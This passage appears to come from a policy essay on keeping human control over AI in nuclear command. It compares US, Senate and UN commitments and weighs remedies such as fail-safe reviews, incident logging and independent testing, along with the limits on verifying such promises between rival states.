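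| **US–China affirmation, 2024** | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything that happens before the decision |
| **US defence act for 2025** | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Warning, intelligence and advice |
| **Senate committee draft, 2026** | No AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Warning, targeting and advice |

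The word "informing" in the American posture review extends the promise to the warning and advice that come before an order. Britain and France made a similar promise with the United States in a July 2022 working paper for an NPT conference. Cotton repeated the American sentence almost word for word in 2025, so the wording outlasted the change of president that January. However, the word "critical" is open to interpretation. The posture review lists five functions of nuclear command, beginning with detection and warning, and an official could argue that nearly every task within them is critical or that very few are. Su and colleagues find that states have not yet clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

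A president can change a posture review without asking Congress, but Congress put its own statement into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Hays quotes the passage, which says AI should not weaken three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. All three concern the weapons or the order to use them, and the passage does not mention the assessment that leads a president to give that order. It states a policy rather than a firm prohibition, because it uses "should" instead of "shall".

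The Senate Armed Services Committee used firmer language in its draft of the 2027 defence act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any decision to start a nuclear launch. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Despite this ban, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI in general.

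The committee has approved the ban, but it will become law only if the Senate and House agree to include it in the final act and the president signs it. In recent years, presidents have usually signed the act in December.

If passed, the committee's draft would forbid a machine to start a launch but would let one recommend the launch, rank the options or pick the targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would also have banned AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out of its draft. Her bill would have closed part of the gap, though perhaps not the most dangerous part, because people have months to check a target list that software helped to prepare in peacetime but only minutes to check a warning of attack.

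The committee's wording also omits decisions to end a nuclear war. The 2022 review promised a human role in decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to begin it. Software that could block or cancel a president's order would not initiate nuclear use, so the draft ban might not apply to it.

### The General Assembly vote of December 2025

Countries without nuclear weapons wanted a broader rule. On 1 December 2025 they got the UN General Assembly to adopt resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies declaring that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they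 carry out those policies. The resolution is not legally binding.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

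*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain and France said they could not support a text that did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run those systems and in what they disclose.

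The Western objection is accurate. The resolution's preamble mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as verifying it, and not for better warning or communications. But the objection is less convincing as a reason to vote no, because the resolution permits AI under human control and the three governments had promised something close to that in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The request to explain how they carry out their policies may also have bothered them, since they keep the details of nuclear command secret.

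A second vote that day suggests that the United States, Britain and France had different reasons for opposing the nuclear resolution. The Assembly also adopted a general resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, but Britain and France did not. Washington had supported a similar text in 2024 but now warned of a "global governance regime" that would bring a critical technology under central control (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States therefore seems to oppose international rules on military AI in general, while Britain and France seem to have objected only to the nuclear text.

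Some of the resolution's supporters worried instead that a rule on controlling nuclear weapons might make the weapons seem acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that its vote did not give permission to use or threaten to use them, and that it wanted complete human control as an interim measure until states eliminated the weapons.

Talks since then have moved slowly. The NPT review conference, a natural place to develop rules for the five recognised nuclear powers, ended in May 2026 without consensus. In June, governments held a three-day informal exchange in Geneva on military AI in general, the first such gathering under UN auspices according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

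The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session as well. India, which had abstained the year before, told the disarmament committee on 19 October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", News India Times (2026) reported. China and the United States affirmed roughly the same principle in 2024. Later in October 2026, the committee approved a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The full Assembly was expected to take up that text in early December, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). The Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts together, so the session's final outcome on nuclear AI was still open at the beginning of November.

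### Human authority without independent information

Lin describes an arrangement that would satisfy most of these commitments without being reassuring. AI processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the attack and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, and no person takes part until the leader reads it. A human is in the loop and holds political control. But the leader has only the machine's information to go on, and automation bias makes the recommendation even harder to reject.

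The earlier example of a warning system, in which about one alarm in a hundred was real, shows what a person in that position can add. Suppose a leader sees only the alarms and cannot tell true ones from false ones. Dismissing nine out of ten would remove nine-tenths of the true and false ones alike, so still only about 1 per cent of the alarms the leader believes would be real. Now suppose an officer first telephones the radar sites, and that this check exposes 99 per cent of false alarms while wrongly dismissing 5 per cent of true ones. Of every hundred alarms, about 0.95 true ones and 0.99 false ones would reach the leader, so nearly half of those would be real (0.95 ÷ 1.94). The improvement comes from the officer's separate source of information, so a rule that requires a person but not such a source would not produce it.

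A lack of time can make independent checks impossible even if the rules require them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative questions what human control means if AI has sped events up so much that people must rely on AI to keep up. Supporters of AI in warning systems expect the opposite effect. Su and colleagues explain that software could process sensor data faster and so might give leaders more time to respond. Which effect prevails depends partly on whether commanders use any time saved to check warnings or to fire sooner.

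Some uses of AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without making or informing a decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the commitments in the table clearly covers these uses, although the UN resolution's preamble mentions the wider military use of AI. Lin imagines a country that lets AI launch non-nuclear attacks on enemy satellites because the satellites guide conventional weapons. If they also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is coming. AI combined with better sensors might also find missile submarines, which would tempt the country using it to strike first and would frighten the other side.

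### Lin's case-by-case test

Lin responds by judging each use of AI separately. He thinks it absurd to let AI order a launch, and equally pointless to object when someone writing a report at a nuclear headquarters accepts a word that software suggests. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would cover both uses. Lin overstates the agreement against letting a computer decide to launch when he writes that nobody has seriously proposed it, because the automatic mode of the proposed American dead hand comes very close.

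For the uses in between, Lin offers six conditions that make an application less risky. Four of them, including time for human review and a clear way to tell whether an answer is right, came up earlier in connection with faulty software. The other two are that mistakes have minor consequences and that businesses already use something similar, which gives the military experience and measures of success to build on. The more conditions a use meets, the better the case for it, but Lin cautions that they measure different things and do not add up to a single score.

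Cyber defence is a useful case for trying out the method, though Lin does not work through it himself. It is a good place to begin because companies already use AI to detect intruders, and specialists can often establish afterwards whether an intrusion was real. But if the software could disconnect a suspicious communications link on its own, a false alarm during a crisis might cut off the president's order, or the order to stop. The program looks much less safe in that role than when it only alerts a technician, which seems reasonably safe. Officials therefore need to apply the method to what the software is allowed to do as well as to the field it is used in.

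The approach is practical for civilians because a defense secretary who cannot interpret a model's parameters can still ask how long an officer would have to check its output and what would happen if someone switched it off. The approach also accounts for the benefits of AI tools. Refusing one that predicts which parts will fail, for example, could leave the forces less reliable than they need to be.

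Its weakness is the assumption that meeting more conditions is always better. A system that assessed missile warnings might have commercial counterparts and an off switch and still give a president a convincing false alarm. For such a system, one failed condition should outweigh several that it meets. Civilians would also depend on the military and its contractors to answer the questions honestly, which is the information problem that agency theory starts from.

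### Remedies that civilians could use

Four proposals would give civilians more to check than a general promise would, though none would give a rival much proof. The entries below are judgements about American institutions.

| Remedy | Civilians who could use it | What a rival could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| **Operational definitions of human control** | The president and defense secretary, through nuclear guidance; Congress, through law | The published wording, but not whether crews follow it |
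| **Fail-safe reviews that cover AI** | The president or defense secretary, who can order one; members of Congress cleared to read it | At most, that a review took place |
| **Records of incidents** | The defense secretary and the armed services committees | Only the incidents the owner chooses to share |
| **Independent testing** | The Pentagon's civilian director of testing, the defense secretary and Congress | Very little, since the owner could test one version and install another |

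An operational definition would state who must do what, and with which information, before the next step may go ahead. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle into safeguards of this kind. For example, a rule could require an officer to confirm any report of an attack with the sensor sites, by a route that bypasses the AI, before the report reaches the president. Inspectors could test that in an exercise and fail a unit that skipped the confirmation. They could not test the Pentagon's existing requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" this way, because it has lacked a clear definition.

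The Senate committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The committee wrote these rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in general, so officials would have to adapt them to missile warning.

Precise rules have drawbacks. If the call to the sensor sites took two minutes, a president under attack might badly want that time back, and an enemy might cut the line. Lin sees some value even in vague phrases such as "meaningful human control", because they lead people to discuss exactly what the human is supposed to do. Rival states may be unable to agree on anything more precise, but a government writing rules for its own forces can be more exact.

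The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out a new fail-safe review, modelled on the American review of 1990–92 but also covering AI. It argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It also observes that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A useful review would need both kinds of specialist on one team, with permission to see each other's secrets.

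Such a review would suit a president or defense secretary better than any other remedy here, because it could follow AI across organisations. Hays complains that responsibility for American nuclear command is still split among too many organisations, even though STRATCOM's commander formally leads it. An outside team could trace a warning from the satellite to the briefing and list every program that altered it. However, the review would soon go out of date, because suppliers update software far more often than governments replace missiles. It would need to be repeated on a fixed schedule, and perhaps after every major change of model.

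The Senate draft would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Sagan found in the Cold War files that officers have good reasons not to report their own mistakes, including protecting their careers. Software could partly solve this problem by logging each output automatically, but someone would still have to decide which entries counted as incidents. If the unit made that decision alone, it would have the same reasons to leave out its mistakes, so civilians would want access to a sample of the raw logs.

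The committee would rely on the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to do the testing. The director's office is valuable for this because it is separate from the services that buy and use the weapons. The testing would be a new and difficult task for the office, but Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. Congress sets the budget and can reject the cut.

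Voters could use only the definitions directly, because governments would keep most of the reviews, incident records and test results secret. The public would have to trust the officials who read them. Publishing the number of incidents, or the date and membership of each review, would let citizens see whether anyone was checking, and it would not reveal how to attack the system.

### Promises that rivals cannot check

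Lin thinks international limits on AI in nuclear forces are very unlikely to work, because nobody could verify them. Past arms control dealt mostly with large objects, and satellites could watch a country build submarines and missile silos or test a missile. But AI development happens indoors, much of it in private companies. Lin expects even highly intrusive inspections to fail, because inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing its code, and its owner could disguise what the code was for.

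Trained models make the problem even harder. An inspector with a complete copy of a model could not tell from it what the model would do in a crisis. The owner could also show the inspector one model and load another the next day. For the same reasons, a country that wanted to reassure its enemies would have trouble proving it had no system for automatic retaliation.

Lin's argument is most persuasive for AI that helps a country attack, such as software for finding submarines, because each side would gain by cheating and would suspect the other of doing so. A promise to keep humans in charge of one's own launch decisions is different. No government wants its software to start a war by mistake, so it has some reason to keep the promise even if nobody is watching. Lin accepts a version of this point when he recommends that countries restrain themselves for their own safety.

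Self-interest does not guarantee restraint, because a government that fears a sudden attack may decide that speed matters more. Su and colleagues expect states to remain inclined towards deeper use of AI because they hope to gain a strategic advantage. They recommend modest steps, including talks in which nuclear-armed states tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising. Such talks would not reveal what any state had installed, but they could warn a government that a planned system would alarm its rivals.

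Governments could also make changes that rivals can see. Lin insists on judging AI together with the forces it supports, and gives the example of missiles in silos. A country that removed these missiles would no longer need to fire them before an attack arrived, so an error in its warning software would be less likely to lead to a launch. Lin does not take a position on whether the United States should do this, and defenders of the missiles would object that having fewer might weaken deterrence. But satellites could confirm that the silos were empty, though not what software a country was running. India has long asked states to take their weapons off high alert. That would be harder to verify than an empty silo, but inspectors could see whether a country stored its warheads apart from its missiles.
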